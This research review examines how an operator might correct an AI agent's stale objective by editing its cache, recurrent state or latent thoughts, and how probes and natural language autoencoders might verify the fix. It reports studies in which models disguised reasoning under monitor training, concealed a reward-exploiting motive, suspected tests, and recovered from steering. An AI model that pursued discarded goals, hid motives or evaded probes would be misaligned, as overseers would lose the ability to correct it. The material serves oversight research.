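In more than half of the examples, an instruction that was no longer in the cache still determined the agent's choice. Deletion also caused 19 other errors, including three invented tool names, so it damaged the model's use of information that should have been unaffected. KVEraser did much better, but it needs to know which passage to remove, and it handles only one continuous passage. Recomputing all the later entries gave the best results and took 10.7 times as long as KVEraser. (This is replay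 from the edit onwards, the exact remedy when the record is complete.)

Telling the model to disregard the file worked better than deleting the entries, but it still failed 38 times. Corrections were more successful in Li's tests, where adding the order's new status at the end of the context produced the right action almost every time. Telling the model to disregard its earlier conclusion and re-evaluate lowered the probability of the right action to 81 per cent. The tests differ in several ways, but Li's correction gave the model a new value to use, whereas the instruction to disregard the file gave it no replacement. For the migration agent, "keep every backup" may therefore work better than "ignore the aim of cutting storage costs".

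When Qwen3-8B reasoned step by step before deciding, updating only the status entries was enough, because the model read the status again. This may also work for other agents that write out their reasoning, but only if they go back to the corrected text. An agent with a long list of conclusions may rely on the list instead.

### Recomputing only part of the cache

Recomputing every later entry takes a lot of computation when the edit comes early in a long run. *Callo* (2026) reports that, for this reason, agent programs usually add to their context instead of editing it. An abandoned goal then stays in the prompt partly because removing it would require too much recomputation.

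Partial recomputation can work well for individual questions. In *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) deleted one of two related facts and recomputed 2 per cent of the later cache entries, choosing the passages most relevant to the next question. Across five models, 89.6 to 100 per cent of answers were then correct. With the same 2 per cent on Qwen3-8B, recomputing whole passages gave 89.6 per cent correct answers, but recomputing the highest-scoring individual tokens gave only 7.3 per cent.

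Mao, Mackey and Lin (2026), in *Contiguity, Not Importance*, recomputed a single stretch of text immediately after the edit. This recovered at least 94 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer, provided the text depending on the edited fact was next to that fact. In the tool test, recomputing a stretch in the same place left 58 wrong choices out of 100. The migration agent is probably more like the tool test, because it has been writing conclusions based on its goal for 18 hours.

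A goal is also harder to repair than a fact because it affects every step. Yu and colleagues' method restores only what the next question needs, and they warn that the unchanged entries may still contain deleted information. If the next step is to check a table, the repair might cover only passages about tables. If a disk later fills up, the agent would attend to passages about storage that the repair did not recompute.

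### When a small edit could be enough

A goal may, however, occupy only a few directions in the state. In the two-number example, it took up one direction, and erasing it took a single operation. If the same holds in a real model, an editor wouldn't need to understand the whole state, only to find those directions and change them while leaving everything orthogonal to them alone.

Redundant copies are much less of a problem if they all point the same way, because one operation can remove them all. There is some evidence that they largely do. Li found that the stored conclusions, although spread over some 10 to 30 features, lay largely along a few shared directions. Changing the main direction affected the decision about 25 times as much as changing a random one.

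In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) changed individual facts in a Mamba model. Each edit added a rank-one matrix (one key vector times one value vector) to one of the model's matrices. After an edit that made Emmanuel Macron the president of England, the model was supposed to give the new answer even to reworded questions, while still associating Joe Biden with the United States. Edits in many early and middle layers scored well on these tests combined. However, they changed the model's parameters, which hold facts from training, and not the state it carries through a run.

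A small edit could correct the migration agent only if the directions that hold its goal carry little of its progress. If the goal takes up m of the 128 directions in a memory and the progress keys are random, erasing it weakens progress by m/128 on average. That is less than 1 per cent for one direction and 23 per cent for 30. Li's experiments involved a choice between two actions, but an aim like cutting storage costs includes a target, ways of reaching it and exceptions, so it may take up more directions.

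The directions would also have to cover every copy of the goal. If the agent formed the goal from a bill and refreshed it from disk warnings, the goal would need to have the same form each time, or the editor would need to find every form in every layer that holds one. The directions would also have to cover any conclusions the agent drew from the goal that remain harmful without it, such as "Archive 7 can go."

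Finally, removing those directions would work only if the agent were using them. A tool can find the words "storage costs" in a state because the agent is pursuing a goal involving them, or because it remembers reading about them. In the second case, erasing the words would remove a memory without changing the agent's behaviour. Only experiments that alter the state of a running model can distinguish the two cases, and their results so far have been mixed.

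## Has editing hidden state been shown to redirect a model?

Researchers can make a language model produce a chosen word by editing its recurrent state, and in some tests this works almost every time. It works much less often when the model has to use the edited concept to infer something else, which is closer to how an agent uses an objective.

### Adding a direction to the state

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, introduced state steering by adapting a method for transformers. That method adds a vector to the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to while the model processes a token. Paulo and colleagues computed a similar vector for the recurrent state:

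state vector = E[s | behaviour] − E[s | opposite behaviour]

Here s is a layer's state and E is an average. Both prompts in each pair contained the same multiple-choice question with two possible answers. The first prompt ended with the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour, and the second ended with the other letter. The researchers recorded the state at that letter, averaged it over each group of prompts, and subtracted the second average from the first to get a vector. Whatever the two groups had in common, such as the topics of the questions, mostly cancelled out. To steer the model, they multiplied the vector by a number, usually between −3 and 3, and added it to the state. A negative number pushes the model towards the opposite behaviour.

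They tested seven behaviours: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility, hallucination, a preference for immediate reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. One of the corrigibility questions asks whether the model would consent to being changed to use more slang. This tests whether the model says it would accept a correction, not whether it actually would.

Paulo and colleagues found that steering the state changed the answers of both recurrent models they tested, Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters and RWKV-v5 with 7 billion, but the effects were modest. Steering Mamba through the residual stream changed the probability of a survival-instinct answer by at most 0.15 in any layer, and had little or no effect on sycophancy and refusal. Adding state steering to residual-stream steering usually increased the effect slightly, by less than state steering achieved alone, but it slightly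 reduced the effect on survival instinct in Mamba. The researchers suggest that editing the residual stream already alters the state, because each layer writes what it receives from the stream into its state.

In their most striking example, they used a single pair of instructions, subtracting the state for "Write in English" from the state for "Use French". They halved the result and added it to RWKV's state just before the model replied to a request for a story about dogs. The model wrote in French about a dog called Harry. Adding a vector for hate minus love at full strength produced a story about sullen dogs with scorched fur.

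This edit happened once and the state carried its effect through the story, whereas residual-stream steering adds its vector again at every token. A correction to a carried objective would need to last in the same way. However, these are selected examples, with no success rate given. The request also didn't specify a language, so the edit had no earlier instruction to override. The migration agent's state, by contrast, would contain 18 hours of work towards the old objective.

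### Reading words from the state

To replace a concept, an editor needs to know which direction in the state stands for it. The tool with which Wang and Reid found "Seattle" in Mamba-2's state provides such directions. Other researchers had developed it for transformers under the name Jacobian lens. For each layer, it computes a matrix

J = average of ∂Z/∂s

where s is the layer's state at one token and Z is the sum of the final layer's outputs at that token and all later ones. The derivative ∂Z/∂s describes how a small change to each number in the state would change those outputs. Wang and Reid averaged it over 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens.

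Multiplying a state by J converts it to the final layer's coordinates, where the model's normal output step can turn it into a ranked list of words. If w is the vector the output step uses for a word, Jᵀw is the direction in the state that, on average, most promotes that word later.

The lens reads the state quite well. Wang and Reid scored it from 0 to 1 on how highly it ranked concepts that a model needed for a task but had not written, such as an intermediate result in a calculation. For Mamba-2, the lens scored higher on the state than on the residual stream in all six kinds of task. On the state, it scored 0.795 for calculations with several operations, against 0.460 on the residual stream, but only 0.101 for poetry.

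But removing readable content from the state did not always change what the model did. In another test, they removed up to ten of the most prominent word directions from Mamba-2's state, at every token and in each of the 33 middle layers. The model still gave all 37 of its earlier correct answers. When they did the same to the residual stream, it gave only 22 of the 37. The model may not have needed the words in its state for these answers, or it may have had the same information elsewhere.

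### Three ways to replace a concept

Suppose a is the direction for the old concept and b is the direction for the new one, both with length 1. Wang and Reid compared three ways of editing a vector x, which can be a state or a residual stream:

signed transfer: x + (xᵀa)(b − a)

coordinate exchange: x + V(P − I)V⁺x

sign-guarded steering: x + |xᵀa|(b − a)

The product xᵀa measures how far x points in the direction of the old concept. Signed transfer subtracts that amount along a and adds it along b. Coordinate exchange computes how much of each concept x contains and swaps the two amounts. (V has the two directions as columns, its pseudoinverse V⁺ extracts the two amounts, and P swaps them.) Sign-guarded steering, which Wang and Reid propose, is signed transfer, except that it ignores the sign of xᵀa.

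The sign matters because a vector can contain a negative amount of a concept. If a and b are orthogonal, the relevant part of x is just two numbers, the amount of the old concept and the amount of the new one:

| Edit | (3, 1) becomes | (−3, 1) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Signed transfer | (0, 4) | (0, −2) |
| Coordinate exchange | (1, 3) | (1, −3) |
| Sign-guarded steering | (0, 4) | (−6, 4) |

When the amount of the old concept is −3, signed transfer and coordinate exchange both reduce the amount of the new concept, while sign-guarded steering raises it from 1 to 4. In general, sign-guarded steering increases the new amount relative to the old one by 2|xᵀa|(1 − aᵀb), which is never negative. Here the gap grows from 4 to 10. But the edit also lowers the old amount from −3 to −6, so it can move the state further from the states the model normally produces.

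### Getting a model to name a concept

Wang and Reid first tested whether these edits could change the next word. One prompt gives a few example questions and answers that name a fruit, an instrument and a bird, then asks for a country. Mamba-1 normally answers "Canada". They tried to replace Canada with Brazil, and counted the edit as successful if Brazil became one of the five most likely next words. Before the edit, every target word ranked outside the top ten.

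Sign-guarded steering of the state and the residual stream together succeeded in 333 of 335 trials on Mamba-2 and in all 621 trials on Nemotron 3.5. Coordinate exchange on both succeeded in only 114 of the same trials on Mamba-2 and 130 on Nemotron. Sign-guarded steering of the state alone succeeded in 258 trials on Mamba-2 and 489 on Nemotron.

These results depended on both the direction and the size of the edit. On Mamba-2, random state edits of the same size never succeeded, and neither did edits in the reverse direction. On Nemotron, random edits succeeded at most 17 times. When Wang and Reid restricted state edits on Mamba-2 to a much smaller fixed size, the target moved up the ranking in 332 of 335 trials but reached the top five in only 49.

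The edits were more intrusive than the single change that produced the French story. Wang and Reid applied them at every token of the prompt, in layers throughout the middle half of the network. Combining edits could also make the result worse. In the Brazil example, sign-guarded steering of Mamba-1's state alone raised Brazil from 20th to second, but steering the state and residual stream together lowered it to 11,560th, and the model produced the fragment "b".

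### Getting a model to use it

An agent has to reason from its objective, not just name it. To finish the migration, the migration agent has to work out which table to move next and what to do when a disk fills up. Wang and Reid tested a much simpler version of this with 90 two-hop questions, in which the model must identify something and then answer a question about it. If an edit replaces Einstein with Newton and the question asks for the person's first name, the model should answer "Isaac".

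Sign-guarded steering rarely achieved this, although it was so good at getting models to name concepts:

| Model | Named the new concept, state edit only | Named it, joint edit | Gave the requested two-hop answer, state edit only | Gave it, joint edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 65% | 96% | 1 of 90 | 4 of 90 |
| Mamba-2 | 77% | 99% | 2 of 90 | 6 of 90 |
| Mamba-3 | 91% | 93% | 16 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
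| Nemotron 3.5 | 79% | 100% | 5 of 90 | 1 of 90 |

Each of the three Mamba models met the test's criterion on one question without an edit, so the state edit added 15 successes on Mamba-3, one on Mamba-2 and none on Mamba-1.

When Wang and Reid edited both the state and the residual stream, the models often gave the new concept itself as the answer. On one question, all four answered "Newton" instead of "Isaac". Mamba-3 did something similar on 74 of the 90 questions and Nemotron on 73. Another edit replaced an elephant with a snake, which made "tongue" the right answer. Mamba-3 answered "tongue" when only its state was edited, but "snake" when both were. Wang and Reid list several possible reasons, including competition between outputs and conflict with the prompt, which still described the old concept, but they can't tell from their data which ones apply.

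If the same thing happened with the migration agent, an edit from "storage costs" to "migration" could make it say its goal was the migration while it kept deleting backups. It might also write the word "migration" where it needed a command.

Some of the failures may be due to the models' limited abilities. The pure Mamba models have only 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters, and Mamba-3 answered 27 of the 90 questions correctly before any edit. A model that can't answer a question about Einstein may also be unable to answer one about Newton.

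The best result for editing the state alone came from a separate version of the two-hop test on Mamba-3, using signed transfer and a lens that counted only the state's immediate effect on its layer's output. After the edit, the model gave the requested answer to 22 of 84 questions, including 14 (48 per cent) of the 29 it had answered correctly before. So a state edit can sometimes change what a model works out, as well as what it says. At a 50 per cent chance of harm, an unchecked edit that worked this often would still be a worse choice than a reset for the migration agent's owner.

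The result also doesn't hold for every model. Mamba-2 gave the requested answer on 1 of 90 questions after signed transfer on its state, the same number as with no edit. In Nemotron, signed transfer worked on 31 of 90 questions when Wang and Reid edited the residual stream. Editing the state as well did not increase that number, and editing the state alone never worked. Nemotron's attention layers kept an unedited KV cache, from which the model could still retrieve information about the original prompt.

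### Reporting an inserted word

A new objective would have to persist in the state after the edit. Wang and Reid came close to testing this by inserting a word into the state while a model read a question, then checking whether the model named the word in its answer. Nemotron named it in 93 of 99 trials, Mamba-3 in 49 of 101, Mamba-2 in 4 of 99, and Mamba-1 in none. Nemotron never named the word when the researchers inserted it into the residual stream instead.

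However, the researchers helped the models a great deal. In the prompt, they told the model that someone might insert a word into its activations and asked whether it detected one. They then started the answer for the model by writing that it did detect an inserted word, so it only had to supply the word. The insertion was also strong, at eight times the average size of the activations. Inserting "lightning" moved that word from 25,338th place to first in Nemotron's ranking.

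The test shows that inserted content can affect a later output, but not that a model would notice the insertion without help or could report an objective it had formed itself. An agent could also name an inserted objective without using it, as the models in the two-hop tests named Newton without working out "Isaac".

### Strengthening what is already there

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (February 2026), Mohan, Gupta and colleagues look for a layer that restricts the flow of information and multiply some of its activations by a constant, rather than choosing a new concept.

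In Mamba with 130 million parameters, researchers chose layer 20 because a measure of how the model uses its parameters rose sharply there. They found that 668 of the layer's 768 groups of activations varied strongly with the input. They set each group to zero in turn and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next word. They then multiplied the activations in the 435 most important groups by 5 and those in another 155 groups by 2.

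Mohan and colleagues report an average improvement of 8.27 per cent across seven models and six benchmarks, but their detailed figures for Mamba are hard to reconcile. They give Mamba's average improvement as 23.32 per cent and its largest as only 17.5 per cent, on an instruction-following test. In a separate comparison on that test, the steered and unedited models both score 72.5 per cent.

Even if the improvements are real, this method can't correct an objective, because multiplying activations by 5 could strengthen the old objective as much as a new instruction. Broader edits can also harm the model. When Mohan and colleagues removed groups of activations connected with factual knowledge, Mamba's perplexity on questions about capital cities rose from 40 to 231, meaning it predicted the answers less well.

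### Editing latent thoughts

Latent thoughts look easier to edit than a recurrent state because each one is a separate vector. Four studies have altered them in models trained with Coconut or similar methods, and their results appear to contradict each other.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, removed all the latent thoughts from small models based on GPT-2. On logic puzzles that involve following links through a graph, Coconut's accuracy barely changed, going from 98.0 to 97.8 per cent. On school mathematics, it fell from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent. The same method therefore produced thoughts that the model could do without on one task but relied on heavily for another. (The models for the two tasks were trained separately, so some of the difference may come from training.)

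Hao and colleagues had found signs that one latent thought could hold several possible next steps on puzzles of the same kind. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a control model that used fixed learned tokens instead of feeding its hidden state back. So someone who finds a plan in a latent thought and wants to edit it can't assume that the model is using that plan.

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped latent thoughts between unrelated questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The accuracy of Llama 3 8B only went from 60.9 to 61.0 per cent. Swapping written reasoning instead lowered accuracy from 62.8 to 43.4 per cent. The latent thoughts did have some influence, because swapping them changed 17.9 per cent of the answers, but the changes mostly balanced out.

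Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, made a smaller change by setting one of six latent thoughts to zero and letting the model continue. This changed around 10 to 20 per cent of answers, or more, for several models on school mathematics, but mostly under 10 per cent on common-sense questions. They also found that the effects often skipped steps, with an early thought directly influencing the last one. Editing a thought in the middle of a sequence could therefore miss the direct influence of earlier thoughts on later ones.

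The strongest evidence that latent thoughts can be steered comes from Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*. They changed an early thought slightly while keeping its length the same. Rotating it towards a direction that supported a particular answer changed 21.5 per cent of answers, and moving it one step in the direction that made the correct answer more likely changed 24.1 per cent. Removing every thought changed only 10.7 per cent, so the edits influenced the answers more than the original thoughts seemed to.

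The results from the four studies fit together better when set out by task and type of edit:

| Study | Edit | Task | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aswal and colleagues | Remove all thoughts | Graph puzzles | Accuracy fell from 98.0% to 97.8% |
| Aswal and colleagues | Remove all thoughts | School mathematics | Accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Exchange thoughts between questions | General knowledge | 17.9% of answers changed, with accuracy almost the same |
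| Li and colleagues | Set one thought to zero | School mathematics | Around 10–20% of answers changed, or more, for several models |
| Chang and colleagues | Make a small edit aimed at an answer | Reasoning problems | 21.5–24.1% of answers changed |
| Chang and colleagues | Transplant all thoughts from another problem | Reasoning problems | 2.5% of answers changed |

Latent thoughts seem to matter most when the model uses them for calculations it can't easily do from the prompt alone. If the written task were enough to determine the migration agent's next action, editing its latent thoughts might achieve little, and the owner would do better to edit the text. If the agent relied on its latent thoughts, editing them could have a large effect, but removing them could also destroy work the owner wanted to keep, as it did in the mathematics test.

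It is less clear whether latent thoughts can carry a whole plan from one situation to another. Chang and colleagues argue that they can, because 48.3 per cent of their transplants shifted the model towards the other problem's answer. But only 2.5 per cent of final answers changed, so the transplanted thoughts rarely determined what the model did. Transplanting written reasoning changed 95 per cent of answers.

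Aswal and colleagues found evidence for the opposite. They ran a model on one mathematics problem, then gave it a different problem while restoring its internal activations at the latent thoughts from the first run. In Coconut, this recovered the original behaviour better than restoring the activations at the prompt did. The latent thoughts could therefore influence the model's behaviour more than the problem in the prompt. The two studies replaced different vectors and used different models, so neither result rules out the other.

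Changing an answer by editing a thought also doesn't prove that the thought contained the answer. On the graph puzzles, where Coconut hardly needed its thoughts, Aswal and colleagues could still change its answers by greatly amplifying the directions it was most sensitive to. Similarly, an owner might steer the migration agent through a latent thought that had nothing to do with why it was deleting backups, and the original objective would still be somewhere else.

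Small edits like those of Chang and colleagues would also be hard to design for an objective. Their gradient method requires the correct answer to choose a direction. A mathematics problem has one correct answer, but an objective such as "finish the migration and keep every backup" requires different actions at different times. The owner would need many examples of good and bad actions to find a direction, and that direction might not work in situations the examples didn't cover.

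### Redirecting agents in games

Experiments with game-playing agents come closer to changing what an agent pursues, because the results are actions over many steps. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network that moves through a maze to reach a piece of cheese. The researchers identified 11 channels, or grids of internal numbers, that seemed to track the cheese's position. They could make the network head for a different square by placing a positive value at the matching point in one of these channels.

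They measured success by how strongly the edited network favoured the path to the chosen square, on a scale from 0 to 1. Editing one channel gave an average of 0.647 in mazes of 13 × 13 squares, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it. A small edit can therefore redirect the network's pursuit, but editing can miss part of what drives it. However, this network has no memory between moves. It receives the whole maze as input each time, so the experimenters were changing something it recomputed at every step, not an objective it carried.

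Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a recurrent agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They found representations of plans inside the agent and showed that editing them changed what it did. This is closer to the migration agent because a recurrent network can carry a plan from one move to the next. However, an agent's plan can change while its objective stays the same. The Sokoban agent could follow a different route and still be trying to get every box onto a marked square, just as the migration agent could delete the backups in a different order.

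### The missing experiment

None of these studies replaced an objective partway through a long run and then measured how much progress the agent kept. The games don't test this even indirectly, because the agent can see its progress on the board and doesn't have to carry it in latent state.

A direct test would need an agent whose objective no longer appeared in any text it read. The experimenters would first have to show that the agent kept pursuing this objective without an edit, since otherwise they might just be giving it a new one. They could then edit the state and compare the agent with an unedited copy and a copy that was fully reset and given the new objective. Arike and colleagues' trading task could be a good starting point, because trades reveal the agent's goal. To test whether the agent kept its progress, the experimenters could have it learn facts about the companies early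 in the run, remove those facts from its text too, and check whether its later trades still used them. The run would also have to continue long enough after the edit to reveal any return to the old objective.

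## How could an operator tell that a correction had worked?

The owner of the migration agent can reread an edited notes file and see that "reduce storage costs" is gone. The owner can't interpret the numbers in an edited latent state by reading them, so they have to translate the state into something readable or test how the agent behaves.

Good behaviour just after an edit is weak evidence that the correction worked, because the agent may relapse later. The agent may also have left the backups alone for an hour only because no disk filled up during that time.

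### Detecting a hidden influence with a probe

In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (August 2026), Ferreira, Aziz and Titov tested whether an observer can tell what influenced an answer when the model's reasoning is latent. They ran versions of the small open model Llama-3.2-1B on school mathematics problems and common-sense questions, each with and without a hint such as "I think the answer is 1020". If the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one, the model had relied on it. A monitor then had to detect this reliance from the hinted run alone.

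One version of the model wrote out its reasoning. Two others, trained with methods called CODI and SIM-CoT, used six latent thoughts instead. The best monitor in most cases was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations as it gives its answer. The table shows the probe's AUROC, which is the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen answer that relied on the hint than to one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. (The figures for familiar question sets follow from the reported changes, so they may be off by 0.01.)

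| Reasoning | Mathematics, familiar set | Mathematics, new set | Common sense, familiar set | Common sense, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Latent (CODI) | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Latent (SIM-CoT) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

Latent reasoning only slightly reduced the probe's ability to detect the hint on familiar questions. The probe did worse on the new common-sense set, and with SIM-CoT it was little better than guessing. A probe for the migration agent could fail in the same way. If the owner trained it on cases where the agent deleted backups, it might not detect the same aim when the agent thins out archives.

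Training the probe also requires examples with known answers. Ferreira and colleagues had these because they ran every question with and without the hint. The owner could run many copies of the agent and label each copy's state by whether it went on to delete backups, but the readout would then depend on behavioural tests.

Written reasoning helped a monitor mainly in mathematics, where the answer contradicted the last step of the written calculation in 79 per cent of cases that relied on the hint and 4 per cent of those that did not. For common-sense questions, where many lines of reasoning can support the same answer, the figures were 26 and 7 per cent. Deleting a backup is probably more like a common-sense question, since an agent can justify it in many ways.

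Training did not reward the models in this study for evading a monitor. Ferreira and colleagues leave open whether latent states would still reveal the hint if it had. They cite earlier work in which training against a monitor led models to disguise their written reasoning, and other work in which attacks defeated probes on activations. Training agents to score well on a probe for old objectives might therefore produce agents that pass the probe but keep those objectives.

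The models' reliance on hints was also artificial, because the researchers had to train them to use hints. Before that training, adding the correct answer as a hint lowered CODI's accuracy in mathematics from 55.5 to 30.7 per cent. Unlike a hint, which affects one answer, an objective affects thousands of steps.

### Translating activations into words

A probe detects only what someone has trained it to detect. Natural language autoencoders, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe the contents of an activation in ordinary English without being told what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build each one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy receives a single activation vector, from one layer at one token, and writes a few short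 passages about it. The second copy reads only those passages and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards the pair for a close match, which the researchers measure as

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (error of the rebuilt vector) / (error of always guessing the average vector)

Both errors are squared and averaged over many vectors. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The training rewards an explanation for helping to rebuild the vector, but does not directly reward it for being true.

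The explanations still recovered things the models had not written. After Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, read the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", the explanation at the line break mentioned a plan to end the next line with "rabbit". An early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Its explanations referred to Russian long before the reply began, which led the researchers to the faulty training data that caused the problem.

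An old objective in a latent state is perhaps most like the hidden motive in one of the audits described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Researchers trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. An investigating agent then tried to find this motive. It succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when it had an autoencoder, even without access to the training data, and in less than 3 per cent when it had no autoencoder.

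The explanations also contain many false statements. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that they were right about general topics around 64 per cent of the time and about specific details, such as quotations or numbers, 24 per cent of the time. One explanation of a text about Korean historical records, for example, named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes, and give more weight to a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens. They can check claims about the input against the transcript, but it doesn't record what the model is trying to achieve.

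A true statement can also mislead. When the researchers looked for signs that a model suspected it was being tested, they flagged 2 of 50 ordinary programming sessions, both of which were conversations about designing tests. Words such as "storage costs" in the migration agent's state could likewise reflect something the agent remembers rather than something it is still trying to achieve.

One way to tell a memory from an aim is to edit the explanation and see what changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the explanation of the couplet, along with related words. They turned both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time, so the model was using at least some of what the explanation described. The owner could try the same on a copy of the migration agent, but a failed attempt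 wouldn't show that the aim was inactive.

### Why a missing readout does not prove a missing goal

An autoencoder might find no mention of storage in the edited state even though the old aim is still there. One possible reason is that the tool is reading the wrong layer. In the audit, an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced references to the hidden motive. Another, trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through, did not, though it did mention some of the habits that came from the motive.

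The operator might also be reading explanations for the wrong tokens. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, it sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test, but the explanations at tokens right next to those words did not mention this suspicion. The operator can't read an explanation for every token, because each one takes about 500 tokens to write, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical for more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript. They also suspect that some information can't be put into words. For instance, a model with an implanted trigger may be unable to name it.

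These autoencoders read the residual stream, so an owner would need to train a new one to read a recurrent state. (The lens that Wang and Reid used does read recurrent states, but it looks for single words and misses some that the model is using.)

The effect of a clean reading depends on how often the tool finds an aim that is present. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the old aim survived the edit, and that the tool never raises a false alarm. If it finds a surviving aim 15 per cent of the time, as in the audit, a clean reading lowers the chance only to

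0.5 × 0.85 / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5) = 46 per cent

This task should be easier than the audit because the owner knows what to look for. If the tool detected a surviving aim 80 per cent of the time, finding nothing would reduce the chance that the aim had survived to 17 per cent. Nobody has measured the detection rate for an objective in a recurrent state.

The check must also be independent of the edit. If the owner uses a lens to find the direction for "storage costs" and removes it, the same lens will show that the direction is gone, however the agent then behaves. Wang and Reid removed the most prominent words from a model's state in this way, and none of the model's answers changed.

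Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a related problem when they steered Opus 4.6 away from representing its situation as a test. Signs of suspicion in the explanations became rarer on all six sets of questions. But the researchers could not observe the model's belief directly, so the result doesn't show whether the steering removed the suspicion or only the part the autoencoder could read.

### How reliable is steering?

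Research on transformers offers the best evidence on how reliably edits change behaviour. In most of this work, researchers steer the residual stream, so the results apply to recurrent states only by analogy, but the work includes larger tests than anyone has run on recurrent states.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of getting two Gemma 2 models to include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in their replies. It used 500 concepts for each layer tested. A language model gave every reply three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it answered the request and how fluent it was. The overall score was their harmonic mean, so a zero on any of them gave zero overall. A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 got 1.5 overall.

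Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than every form of steering, and finetuning came second. Directions computed from the difference between two averages were among the best at detecting a concept, but not at steering towards it. A direction that reliably detects the migration agent's old aim may therefore be a poor one to edit.

The ranking of methods is open to dispute. Wu and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features, performed poorly. But *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used a supervised method to choose and label the features, and came close to finetuning on the same benchmark. How well an edit works depends heavily on the choice of direction.

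A correction can work well on average and still fail on some inputs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that the effect of steering varied greatly between inputs, and that for several concepts it failed after reasonable changes to the prompt. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) notes that steering can have the opposite of the intended effect on some answers. Across 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour, Braun found that a steering direction was more likely to be reliable when the examples used to compute it pointed in similar directions, and when the examples that showed the behaviour were cleanly separated along it from those that didn't. The owner could check both conditions before making an edit.

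Rare failures matter more over a long run. If an edited agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of acting on its old aim at each decision, independently of the others, it would have a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 decisions.

Braun also found that differently worded examples gave noticeably different directions for the same behaviour, and that the directions worked about equally well. This suggests that removing one direction may leave others through which the model can still produce the behaviour.

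### Does the effect last?

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), researchers steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts over conversations of 20 turns. They counted the replies that both expressed the concept and were fluent:

| Method | First turn | Last turn |
|---|---|---|
| The new method | 93% | 80% |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 91% | 71% |
| Linear-AcT, another steering method | 52% | 37% |
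| CAA, which adds the difference between two averages | 36% | 10% |

With the new method, the share of replies that expressed the concept rose from 95 to 98 per cent, so the decline came from worse fluency. CAA collapsed because the model began repeating itself. An owner who tested only for the new objective could miss this damage, which might not appear until long after the edit.

How often the researchers apply the steering also affects how long it lasts. *DIAL* (2026) presents a method that steers at every token. Its score for expressing a concept, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 1.13 at the second turn to 0.69 at the tenth. When the researchers gave the concept only once, in the first message, the effect had almost disappeared by the tenth turn. A version trained on long contexts held up much better, so this fading is not inevitable.

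*VALUEFLOW (2026)* describes a similar result for values. Researchers prompted models at the start of a conversation to express strong benevolence or its opposite, and the effect faded towards neutral over 100 turns.

An edit made once to a recurrent state has to last without such reinforcement. The edit that produced RWKV's French story lasted for the length of that story. But these experiments all measure how quickly something added fades. An edit that removes an objective might last longer, because there may be nothing left to restore the objective. If the agent's transcript, files or surroundings favour the old objective, however, the agent could return to it as the edit fades.

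### Models that recover from steering

Some models return to their original task while the steering is still on. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues asked models 38 practical questions and steered them towards unrelated topics at every token. They asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. It began writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation of probability.

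Llama-3.3-70B restarted in this way in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 steered replies and improved its answer in 3.8 per cent. Four smaller models improved theirs less than 1 per cent of the time. Without steering, no restarts occurred in 7,892 replies. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track whenever it went off topic raised its share of improved replies to 14.8 per cent. These figures cover only announced restarts, so they would miss cases where a model returned to the topic without comment.

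Much of the effect came from the model's own text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings of these replies to the same model without steering, it restarted more often, in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases. About 95 per cent of those restarts improved the answer, compared with about half when steering was still on. So a model can detect from what it has written that it has left its task, without needing to detect the steering.

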